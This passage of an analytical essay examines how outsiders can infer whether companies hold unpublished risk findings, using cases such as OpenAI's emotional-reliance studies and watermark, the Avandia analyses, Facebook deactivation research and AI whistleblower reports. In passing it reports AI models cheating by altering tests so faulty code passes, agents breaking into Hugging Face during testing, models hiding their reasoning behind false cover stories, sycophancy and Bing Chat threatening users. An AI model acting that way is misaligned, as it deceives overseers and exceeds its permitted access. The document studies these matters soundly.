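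The researchers ran the classifiers about 36 million times on more than 3 million conversations. Among some 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers then compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users. The chatbot used pet names in 11.2% of conversations with people who strongly agreed that it was a friend, and in 0.8% of those with people who strongly disagreed.

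Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the second study, a randomised trial, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

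People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. The differences were small. One standard deviation of extra daily use went with about a tenth of a point more dependence on a five-point scale. Participants chose how far to exceed the five minutes, so lonely people may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than using none.

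This work was under way for much of the time between the promise and the results. Phang and colleagues analysed conversations from October and November 2024 and surveyed users in mid-November. Before the trial, the team ran a pilot with about 100 people and registered its research questions. An outsider who looked for results in January 2025 would have found only a five-month-old promise. Yet 4,076 people had already answered the study's survey, which appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website and asked, among other things, whether they considered ChatGPT a friend.

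Early results can also be misleading. In the autumn data, most classifiers detected emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. If an employee had leaked that comparison over the winter, OpenAI would have seemed to be hiding evidence that its voice feature encouraged attachment. But in the trial, Fang and colleagues found more emotional signs among people assigned to text. People who choose voice may want a different kind of conversation, and the two analyses counted the signs differently. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to wait for the trial before publishing the first comparison.

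OpenAI's announcement *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) shows how a figure can mislead when it is given without its method. It describes an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which sounds like 40 million conversations. The number is probably rounded up from 36 million classifier runs, which would count each conversation about 12 times. Readers could work this out because the accompanying paper was public, but they could not have done so from a figure an executive quoted in an interview.

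OpenAI kept only part of its promise. It had also said it would study how the model's other features, combined with voice, might drive users' behaviour. The trial compared voices, but participants in both the text and voice groups had the memory feature switched on, so it could not isolate the effect of memory. Both studies also excluded people who said they were under 18. Someone tracking the promise should mark emotional reliance among adults as studied and the rest as open.

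### The text watermark

In August 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had built a tool to identify text written by ChatGPT and had not released it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* explains that the tool slightly changes how the model selects tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its replies. This leaves a pattern, or watermark, that a reader won't notice but a detector can find.

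According to The Decoder (2024), staff had discussed the project for about two years and the tool had been ready for about one. The *Journal*, as quoted by Willison (2024), reports that a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. But when OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, nearly a third said the tool would put them off.

Internal documents described the watermark as 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. That figure could be the tool's accuracy on both human and ChatGPT writing, or only the share of ChatGPT's writing it catches. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 1,000. Under the first reading, the tool catches 999 of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 9,000. Under the second, if the tool also flagged 1% of human writing, it would wrongly flag 90 essays. The leaked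 figure is good evidence that OpenAI had tested the tool, but it offers little evidence about whether a university could safely use it.

Gizmodo noted that OpenAI updated a blog post from May on the Sunday of the report, publicly confirming the tool after a figure about it had leaked. OpenAI wrote that people could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it. It was also concerned that the tool could stigmatise the use of AI by non-native English speakers. It attributed this second concern to its own research but gave no figures, so it partly explained one unreleased result by vaguely mentioning another.

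The user survey suggests a commercial reason as well. Someone at OpenAI thought the possible loss of customers was worth measuring, and the results were discouraging. The survey could plausibly have influenced the decision, but the technical objections are also real, and the reports describe a divided leadership. Different executives may have opposed the release for different reasons.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI suppressed a finding about a risk. The watermark is a product, and the accuracy figure makes it look good. The surveys measured demand for detection. Only the unpublished research on people writing in a second language seems to have examined a possible harm. In August 2024 OpenAI was still considering the watermark while it researched alternatives.

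Columbia Journalism Review points out that in the summer of 2023, OpenAI and other companies told the White House they would develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, "such as a watermarking system". OpenAI's text tool was ready at about that time. Anyone who checked on this public commitment in early 2024 could have concluded that OpenAI had no working text watermark, when it had one and was arguing about whether to release it. From outside, silence about this finished work looked much the same as silence about emotional reliance while that study was still in progress.

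### Announcing a result without releasing it

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, are not an immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the US government's newer standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

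This differs from suppression in three ways. Outsiders know the results exist without having to infer it from job advertisements or departures. The government has the findings and can act on them. The companies have also told everyone else to respond by moving to the newer standards sooner.

Anthropic's earlier conduct supports its explanation that it held back the December findings for security reasons. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, so attackers had little to gain from the paper. The December findings concern cryptography that is in use, so attackers would have more to gain from them. Both companies are also bringing forward the replacement of their own cryptography by several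 years, to the first half of 2027, an expense that suggests they believe their own warning.

Still, the public has to take much on trust. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the statement names no algorithm and leaves open whether the flaws affect the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. Official descriptions of the danger also conflicted. On 2 December, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but a notice it issued the same day with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm people.

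The companies also identified themselves only after those notices had revealed that American AI companies had discovered the flaws. They say they reported the flaws promptly, but outsiders can't check this without knowing when the companies discovered them.

The statement sets no date for publishing the methods. The security argument for withholding them should weaken as organisations replace the vulnerable cryptography, and once hardly anyone relies on it, the companies will need a different reason to keep withholding them.

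### No reference at all

Microsoft said nothing publicly about Bing Chat's threats to its users and did not even promise to follow up. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, the company patched the problems and moved on because a report was not in its public relations interests.

That may be the right motive, but it assumes that Microsoft had something to report. Engineers can patch a chatbot without learning why it misbehaved, for example by shortening conversations or blocking hostile replies. Microsoft's staff may have traced the threats to particular training decisions and kept the answer private, or they may have stopped investigating once the threats stopped. Outsiders can't tell which, because they have no promised study, mention of internal findings or leaked figure to go on.

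If Microsoft had promised a report, journalists could have asked when it was due, and a refusal to answer would have been news. Without that promise, they have to ask whether there was an investigation at all, and Microsoft loses little by not replying.

### Keeping a register of references

Outsiders could collect such references systematically instead of noticing them only after a scandal. One document can supply several. These all come from the GPT-4o system card:

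| What OpenAI wrote about | Kind of reference | What would complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Studying emotional reliance | Promise | A study of users over time, which appeared in March 2025 |
| Tracking how well its copyright safeguards work | Promise | Figures from after the model's release |
| A "forthcoming" account by outside partners of tests in African languages | Promise | A publication by the partners |
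| "Anecdotal evidence" that background noise and interruptions weaken the model's safeguards | Vague mention | The number of tests and failures |
| A system that catches 100% of meaningful departures from the approved voices | Figure with little of its method | The number of recordings tested |

A register would start with system cards, recorded talks, patents and testimony. Researchers could search them for phrases such as "we intend to", "forthcoming" and "internal testing", and save a dated copy of each page, because companies revise what they publish. OpenAI confirmed its watermark by editing a three-month-old post. The abstract of the emotional use study first reported over 4 million conversations, and a later version changed this to over 3 million.

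A patent application can reveal old research but rarely current work, because the US patent office normally keeps applications confidential for 18 months. Applicants may also include "prophetic examples", which describe experiments that nobody has carried out. They are supposed to write these in the present or future tense, so a result in the past tense is better evidence that somebody ran the experiment.

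For each reference, the researchers would record the exact words and the date, and decide in advance what would count as fulfilling it. If a promise has two parts, each part needs its own entry. The researchers should also search for results under the names of outside collaborators. MIT researchers led the paper on the emotional reliance trial, and the system card lists three outside collaborators on the African language tests, so a search of OpenAI's own publications could miss both.

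A register with enough entries would show how long companies usually take to fulfil their promises. Suppose it contains 50 promises, all at least two years old. Companies fulfilled 20 in the first year and 10 in the second, and 20 remain open. Anyone who had treated the 30 promises still open after one year as suppressed findings would have been wrong about at least a third of them, because companies fulfilled 10 the next year. The calculation should leave out promises less than two years old, because counting them as broken would make companies look less reliable than they are.

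When a promised study is well overdue, the researchers can ask the company separately whether it began the study, whether it finished, and whether it plans to publish. Separate questions make it harder for the company to cover all three with one vague answer. The researchers then add the reply to the register as a new reference with its own date. A company that answers "we decided not to pursue this" has said that no finished study exists. If one later emerges, the false answer will be evidence of concealment.

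## Outside studies that match a company's own unreleased findings

A company may mention an unreleased result only after outsiders have published the same one. Even before the company discloses anything, the outside study shows that the question could be answered. If academics answered it with public data, a company with better data and more money probably could have too.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that existing methods can measure a certain harm. If they can, there is a 60% chance that the company has measured it. If they can't, the company can't have measured it. The chance that the company has a result is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. When academics publish a measurement, that chance rises to 60%, because the publication shows that the methods work. The remaining 40% is the chance that the company could have measured the harm but didn't.

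The rise is smaller if everyone already knew that the methods worked, or if the outsiders used a method so new that the company had hardly had time to try it. The inference can also be wrong. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had built one years earlier.

Proof that a company already had a result has to come from the company, either in a statement or in files that later become public. The drug maker GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) supplied both.

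### Two analyses of one diabetes drug

In 1999, the FDA approved rosiglitazone, a drug that GSK sold as Avandia to lower blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Diabetes already puts people at high risk of heart disease, so a treatment that caused heart attacks could do more harm than good.

GSK twice combined the results of its own trials to look for such an effect. Moncef Slaoui, then its head of research, described both analyses to Congress in *Statement of Moncef Slaoui, PhD* (2007). The first, finished in September 2005, covered 37 trials. Among patients on Avandia, 2.24% had ischaemic events, in which too little blood reaches the heart, compared with 1.71% of the other patients. Slaoui said this 29% increase was not statistically significant, while Senate investigators later wrote that it was. By a simple test, a gap that large would arise about 5% of the time if the drug had no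 effect. That is the usual cutoff for significance, so whether the increase was significant could depend on the method.

GSK then added five more trials. Meanwhile, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic were studying the same question without access to GSK's patient records, and they published their results as *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (2007).

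| | GSK's second analysis | Nissen and Wolski |
|---|---|---|
| Date | GSK reviewed the results in March 2006 | Published on 21 May 2007 |
| Trials | 42 | 42 |
| Patients on rosiglitazone | 8,604 | 15,560 |
| Patients in comparison groups | 5,633 | 12,283 |
| Data | Individual patients' records | Public summaries of each trial |
| Outcome | Ischaemic events | Heart attacks |
| Estimated increase | 31% (95% confidence interval 1% to 70%) | 43% (3% to 98%) |

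The estimates are close, and their ranges overlap almost completely. In GSK's analysis, 1.99% of patients on the drug had an event, compared with 1.51% of the others, a difference of about five patients in every thousand.

The two analyses shared many of their trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the drug than if they had used separate sets of patients. The main difference was that Nissen and Wolski could include two large trials, DREAM and ADOPT, whose results came out after GSK had finished. The overlap hardly matters for showing that GSK had a similar result 14 months earlier.

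Both analyses also had weaknesses. Nissen and Wolski counted 86 heart attacks among patients on the drug (0.55%) and 72 among the rest (0.59%), so in the raw totals the drug looks slightly safer. The increase they found appears only when one compares patients within each trial and then combines the comparisons. This is the right method, because the trials differed in how ill their patients were and in what share of them received the drug. The FDA considered GSK's result potentially biased because GSK had pooled patients across trials without preserving those comparisons. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, warned that when trials record so few events, the choice of method can substantially change the result.

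GSK saw Nissen and Wolski's paper before publication because Steve Haffner, a GSK consultant who was reviewing it for the journal, faxed the confidential manuscript to the company on 3 May 2007. The Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010) quotes the company's internal reaction. A GSK statistician found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings as presented". On 8 May Slaoui wrote to colleagues that "FDA, Nissen and GSK all come to comparable conclusions" about ischaemic events. The next day Colin Dollery, a senior adviser, called Nissen's analysis "very similar to our own".

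When the paper appeared, GSK said that it strongly disagreed with the conclusions and that they rested on incomplete evidence and a limited method. A company can accept a calculation and still doubt that it proves harm, and Nissen and Wolski acknowledged the limits of their method. But GSK was partly responsible for the incomplete evidence, because it had offered Nissen patient records only if a GSK statistician did the analysis. Nissen had refused in order to stay independent.

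### Did GSK suppress the result?

GSK told the FDA about the first analysis in October 2005 and the second in May 2006, according to Slaoui, and made a formal submission that August. It also informed the independent boards that monitored patients' safety in its continuing trials. Andrew von Eschenbach, who ran the FDA, confirmed to Congress that GSK had made the August submission.

The FDA said nothing publicly about the data for nine months. Along with the pooled analysis, GSK had submitted a study of insurance claims from 33,363 patients. It found 1.75 heart attacks or related procedures per 100 patient-years on rosiglitazone and 1.76 on other treatments. Von Eschenbach said the FDA had wanted to re-analyse this conflicting evidence before commenting, partly because frightened patients might stop taking their medicine.

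GSK also posted its pooled analysis online no later than 1 June 2007, when the medical journal's editors mentioned the posting in a letter. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of unpublished medical research, points out that neither GSK nor the FDA widely communicated the finding to scientists and the public.

Nissen and Wolski took 35 of their 42 trials from the same website, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal. In an interview, *How a New Understanding of Drug or Drug Class Pharmacology*, Nissen calls the site "a treasure" and says it came out of a lawsuit. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, had sued GSK for failing to publish negative trials of an antidepressant, and the settlement required the company to disclose the results of all its trials.

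The Senate investigators argue that GSK had a duty to warn patients, and that its executives instead tried to minimise the findings. GSK rejected the report as essentially "cherry-picked" evidence, saying that it had shared its data with regulators and posted its analyses "for all to see". Both sides have a point. Few doctors would look for a drug's risks in a company's online register, but a result that the regulator has and anyone can download is not secret, so the second analysis was poorly publicised rather than suppressed once GSK had posted it.

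GSK did withhold other safety data on Avandia, and in 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to failing to report that data to the FDA between 2001 and 2007. The Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* describes the missing data as coming from certain post-approval studies, including two that GSK undertook because European regulators were concerned about the drug's effects on the heart. It does not mention the pooled analysis, which the FDA had. Someone who knew only about the guilty plea and the match with Nissen and Wolski could easily have concluded, wrongly, that GSK had withheld the pooled analysis from the FDA.

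Scientists still disagree about how dangerous rosiglitazone is, but that doesn't change what GSK had calculated by 2006. GSK's own long-term trial, RECORD, found no increase in heart attacks, and independent experts who re-examined its data at the FDA's request confirmed this, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) used patient records from 33 trials and found a 33% increase in a combined measure of heart attacks, heart failure and deaths. It also found a 17% increase in heart attacks alone, which could be due to chance.

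### A month without Facebook

In the Meta case, the outside research came first. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of leaving Facebook for the four weeks before the American elections of November 2018. They asked 2,743 users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts, randomly chose some of them to do it, and checked that they had.

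People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. They used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

Meta's private pilot lasted one week, and its slides date from September 2020, six months after this paper appeared in a journal. Both studies found that people felt better without Facebook, but outsiders cannot compare the effects because the size of Meta's is not public. The academic paper came first, so it is not an outside replication of Meta's result. It was still useful to outsiders in 2020 because it showed that the experiment was possible. Meta could run one more easily than any university, so outsiders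 could have guessed, correctly, that it would try.

The agreement mostly doesn't answer Meta's objection that participants felt better because they expected to. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, argued in a post quoted by Fast Company that such a result "doesn’t show anything about the actual effect of using the platform". The academic experiment had no placebo either, so if expectations distorted one study, they probably distorted the other in the same direction. The two would then agree even if Facebook had no effect on mood.

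Stone's statement is too strong, because expectations don't explain some of the academic results as easily. People who think Facebook is bad for them might report a better mood because of that belief, but they have no obvious reason to do worse on questions about the news. Allcott and colleagues therefore found a real, harmful effect of leaving Facebook. The lasting fall in Facebook use is also a change in behaviour, though people could have stayed away because their lives had improved or because they believed they had.

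A better test would vary participants' expectations. Researchers could tell half the participants that earlier studies had found benefits from leaving, and tell the other half that the evidence was mixed. If both halves improved equally, expectations would be a poor explanation for the improvement. Repeating the original experiment with more people would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

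### What a match would look like in AI

A complete AI case would need a dated outside result, a statement from the developer that it had already found the same thing, and some way to date the private work. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 has only some of these elements. The company's expert testers had doubts before the public did, but they hadn't measured the problem, and OpenAI later confirmed widespread complaints rather than an outside study.

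This is much weaker than the Avandia evidence, and neither case can show how often AI companies already hold the results that outsiders publish.

An outside result is also stronger evidence that a developer knew about a problem if the developer was likely to see that problem in its ordinary work. Models sometimes cheat on tasks, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. A developer can notice this during training because it has the scores and the records of what the model did. If outsiders document frequent cheating in a released model, there is a good chance the developer had already seen some of it, though it may never have counted the cases.

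A developer can't measure persuasion by accident, because it has to recruit people, record their opinions, let them talk to the model and record their opinions again. An outside experiment proves that such a study is possible, but it is weak evidence that the developer has run one. Sycophancy is easier to study, because researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a hint of what the user believes, and compare the answers.

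Data extraction means getting a model to repeat text from its training data. The developer has a large advantage in measuring this because it can search the training data directly, while outsiders must compare the model's output with whatever copies of the text they can find. But the extraction may depend on an odd prompt that none of the developer's staff tried, so the company didn't necessarily find the problem before outsiders did.

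If a developer claims to have known about a problem, its wording matters. "We were aware of this issue" could mean that staff had measured the problem, that someone had suspected it, or that they had read a draft of the outsiders' paper the week before. "We measured this in March and found it in 12% of cases" identifies a result that people can ask to see. Developers also have a reason to exaggerate what they knew, especially if they have since fixed the problem, because being caught by surprise looks incompetent. GSK's emails are more convincing than a press statement would be, because Slaoui and Dollery were writing to colleagues and gained nothing by admitting that a critic's numbers resembled their own.

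### Quick rebuttals and quick fixes

GSK rebutted Nissen and Wolski on the day their paper came out. GSK had already studied the risk, but outsiders couldn't reliably infer this from the speed of the rebuttal, because the manuscript had leaked to GSK 18 days earlier. GSK had an eight-page critique by 4 May and was drafting "key messages" by 9 May, and the Senate Finance Committee found that more than 40 executives received the leaked results or heard about them. A company that had never studied the risk could have used those 18 days in the same way.

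Two weeks after the paper, GSK also offered a milder result. Slaoui told Congress on 6 June that the journal had, the day before, published interim findings from RECORD, a trial with more than 4,400 patients. He called the findings "very reassuring". Disclosure theory predicts that a company that had been holding the figure back would respond this way, and from outside GSK looked like an example.

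By Slaoui's account, though, GSK decided only in May 2007 to analyse the trial early. Patients had been in the trial for years, so there were data to analyse before there was a result. Internal documents from 2005 show that GSK knew the trial was recording events in about 3.5% of patients a year instead of the planned 11%, which made it less able to detect a difference. One of the trial's authors privately asked what would stop Nissen from adding the new heart attacks to his own analysis and strengthening his case.

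AI companies can have advance notice of an outside study for ordinary reasons. Security researchers often report a flaw privately and give the developer weeks to respond, and journalists send companies a study for comment before publication. Before drawing conclusions from a company's fast reply, an outsider should ask the researchers when the company first saw their work.

A company's fast reply to an outside study is evidence of earlier research if it contains something the company could not have produced in the time available. If a developer had two weeks' notice and its rebuttal cites a survey that followed users for six months, the survey must have begun before the notice. A rebuttal that only criticises the outsiders' sample or statistics is not such evidence, because a good statistician could write it from the paper alone.

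A quick fix is even weaker evidence that a company had already studied a problem. OpenAI could quickly withdraw its sycophantic update without understanding the cause, because it still had the previous version. A developer can also block a particular prompt within hours of reading about it. A quick fix would be stronger evidence if the developer had needed to collect examples, retrain the model and test it again, since that work usually takes longer. Even then, the company might have been working on a related problem and found that the same remedy helped.

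### How independent are the outsiders?

Outside researchers may have closer ties to a company than their papers disclose. If an academic learned of a private result from a collaborator at the company and then set out to reproduce it, the match is still good evidence that the private result exists. But the two groups did not choose the question independently, and they may have shared methods or data.

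In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (January 2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them or collaborated with their staff recently enough that the journal's rules would call for disclosure. They found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have learned of one from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

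The true figures are probably higher. The researchers checked journal editors' CVs and found that public records had shown only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

These ties are often slight. Only 21% of the authors had one, but the study counts a whole paper if a single author does. A Microsoft grant counts even if the paper is about Facebook. One of the researchers behind the study was named on a $50,000 Meta grant, though he received no money from it. The study did not test whether authors with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies, so it would be wrong to dismiss half of these papers as company research.

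It did find that ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves shape what spreads. Research on mental health, the subject of the Facebook experiments, had about the average share of ties. Companies may steer researchers away from their products, or they may support people who were already more interested in studying users. Either way, if academics with company ties have published little about a product's design, that is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

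A researcher independent of one company can also have ties to another. Nissen had no stake in Avandia's success, but he disclosed research funding from several drug makers, including Takeda, which made the rival drug Actos. He required companies to give his consulting fees to charity. His industry ties don't make his calculation wrong, and GSK's own statistician could not fault it.

Reviewers' ties to industry matter too, because reviewers see results before publication. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could identify 82 reviewers of the social media papers, and about 30% had recent ties to the industry. Most reviewers presumably keep manuscripts confidential, but Haffner did not. A technology company with a similar contact could prepare its response before the paper was published.

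## Employee testimony, official questions and compelled disclosure

People inside a company know whether it studied a risk, and some know why the public never saw the result. Cayce Savage and Victor DeNoble could each name a study, say who stopped it and give the reason they had heard. An official with the power to demand sworn answers and internal documents can learn the same things without waiting for anyone to come forward. Job advertisements, missing papers and team closures reveal almost nothing about why a company withheld a study.

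Most testimony about AI companies is less specific than Savage's or DeNoble's. Employees often warn about what might happen, or describe something they saw in a test, without claiming that the company has a finished study.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, and the six who signed anonymously included all four who were still at OpenAI.

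The signatories wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about their systems' limitations, their protective measures and "the risk levels of different kinds of harm". The last phrase comes closest to a claim about unpublished findings, but they do not identify a study or a date. They list risks including manipulation, misinformation and loss of control of AI systems, but do not connect the unpublished information to any of them. The information could be the results of a completed experiment, or just what staff learn from using a model before its release.

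The letter's signatories had good reasons to be vague. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and they wanted to win four commitments from the companies, including an anonymous way to raise concerns and an end to agreements that ban criticism. The letter is weak evidence that any particular study exists, because people might have signed it whether they knew of a suppressed finding or only thought their employer was careless.

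William Saunders, one of the signatories, later wrote *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, which defines a risk-related concern as an "argument that a system is causing now or could cause harm". An employee can make such an argument without any data.

The headline of Burga's *TIME* article, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (2024), implies that the companies knew of specific dangers and concealed them. The signatories had made a weaker claim, that they did not think all the companies could be relied on to share what they knew. OpenAI replied with the same general defence of its safety record that it later gave to Kokotajlo, which did not reveal what unpublished information it had.

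### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) supports insiders who want to report concerns about AI. In March 2026 it reviewed 22 cases that it had chosen from more than 70. Six involved named people and 16 involved anonymous sources.

AIWI describes two of the six named cases as suppression of knowledge about AI risks: the Right to Warn letter, which identifies no study, and Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google over a paper that was public three months after she left. Frances Haugen's case has the best evidence of unpublished research, because she copied Meta's internal studies, but AIWI lists it under product safety. A count of suppressed findings based on AIWI's categories would therefore include two doubtful cases and omit Haugen's.

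The other three named cases are also about product safety. In one, Shane Jones warned Microsoft that its image generator produced violent and harmful pictures. AIWI reports that Microsoft changed the product and that Jones still works there. A complaint like this is good evidence that a product can do harm, but it doesn't show whether the company had measured how often it does.

AIWI invited the whistleblowers to comment on the case studies and endorse them but did not contact the companies, so its review is best read as a record of what insiders allege. AIWI also found that all six named cases affected the company, but it counted public scrutiny as an effect, and a case that attracted no scrutiny would probably not have made the list.

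AIWI takes the anonymous cases from press reports and other public material, and sometimes drops the original hedging. For example, it states as fact that OpenAI "suppressed internal research on AI's negative economic impacts", but this was an allegation by unnamed people who spoke to *WIRED*, and no published account identifies a withheld result.

Some of the anonymous accounts point to unstudied risks instead. According to AIWI, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two or three people in its safety organisation for most of 2025, and OpenAI cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Two or three people can't study many risks, so if the account of xAI is right, neglect is a good explanation for most of what the company did not publish that year.

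AIWI also reports that OpenAI built a tool that used internal Slack messages and email to identify which employees had seen leaked information. If staff expect the company to trace leaks to them, fewer will leak, so the absence of leaks is weaker evidence that the company isn't suppressing findings about risk.

### Warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

In September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests of their abilities. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. Business Standard reprinted the opening of the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't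 doing enough about security* (2026).

This is much better evidence than the Right to Warn letter. Reporters saw the messages, which predate the break-in, so the employees could not have adjusted their story to fit later events. The emails also record the executives' reason.

OpenAI was measuring what the models could do, but the employees complained that it was not watching closely enough what the models did in the meantime. They were therefore describing behavior that was at least partly unstudied, not a suppressed finding. The reported reason was the release schedule, and nothing in the account suggests that executives feared what closer monitoring would reveal, so neglect describes the decision better than avoidance does. The headline's "ignored" is slightly inaccurate, because the executives replied and refused.

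OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company took every safety report and concern seriously and had internal channels for raising them, according to Yang's Chinese-language summary of the story for DoNews (2026). He added that OpenAI had slowed some AI development and needed to improve its security faster. His answer doesn't explain why the executives turned down these two employees.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If they were right, OpenAI can't say that nobody there had thought about security. But those concerns were about how the company protected itself, and the people who raised them had not necessarily thought about models escaping from a test.

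### Fears about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios published the broadest of these reports, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

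The report mixes several kinds of claim, which deserve different weight:

| What the sources said | Kind of claim | What it shows about a study |
|---|---|---|
| Models smarter than people will be able to trick them | Prediction | Nothing |
| Executives may choose profits over safety | Opinion about motives | Nothing |
| The models were difficult, or even impossible, to control in internal tests | Summary of test results | Somebody ran tests |
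| The most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave a false "cover story" | Observation | Somebody compared what the models wrote with what they did |

The last two are fairly good evidence that the companies have unpublished results, because it would be hard to call a model's stated reasoning a cover story without some evidence of what the model was really doing. But Mills gives no test names, dates or failure rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the models hid their reasoning in half of the tests or in a few memorable ones. The two dozen sources also didn't all witness the same experiment. Some worked outside the companies, and many may have been repeating what colleagues had told them.

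It is too early to call these results suppressed. The models were new, and a company normally publishes its safety tests when it releases a model. Part of the problem was also already public, since people at OpenAI had acknowledged that its models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor.

Neither company denied the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. If the companies never release these models, though, they may never write the safety reports that would have contained the test results, so outsiders should ask what happens to those results.

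### Questions that a company has to answer

Employees choose what to talk about, but an official can ask a company directly whether it has studied a risk. Until someone asks, the company's silence could mean that it never studied the risk, that it suppressed the results, or something else. Once the company answers, outsiders have a dated statement from a known author, which later evidence can prove false.

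How informative a company's answer is depends on the wording of the question, as Meta's "No" to the Senate showed. Suppose 40 out of 100 companies have studied a risk, and the 60 that haven't all say "no". If the question is loosely worded, half of the 40 might also honestly say "no" under some reading of it. A "no" would then come from 20 companies with a study and 60 without one, so it would lower the chance that a company has a study only from 40% to 25%. If the question were precise enough, and the penalty for lying serious enough, that only 5% of the companies with a study said "no", the same answer would lower the chance to about 3%.

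A precise question would cover unfinished work and informal analysis as well as completed studies. It would require dates and, separately, an account of who decided whether to publish and why. The company would also have to explain anything it left out, because a refusal is informative only if outsiders can see what the company refused to answer.

### The FTC's orders on companion chatbots

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked seven companies questions of this kind: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. In announcing the inquiry, the FTC said it wanted to know "what steps, if any" they had taken to evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. Employee warnings had helped prompt the inquiry. Commissioner Holyoak cited reports that companies' own staff might have warned them that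 they were doing too little to protect young users.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to respond. A company official had to swear to the answers and explain any that were incomplete. The order's definition of research covered interviews, data analyses, experiments that show users different versions of a product, and outside studies the company had obtained.

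| What the FTC asked for | What the answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| All research on a possible link between the product and harm, with its findings | A finished study, published or not |
| The dates when each piece of research began and ended | A study that stopped early |
| Any detection, measurement or analysis of how common or severe a harm is | A count taken from chat logs, even if nobody called it a study |
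| All documents about concerns that employees or contractors had raised | A warning or proposal that never led to a study |
| Safety measures that the company considered, and its reasons for rejecting any | Whether managers acted on what they knew |

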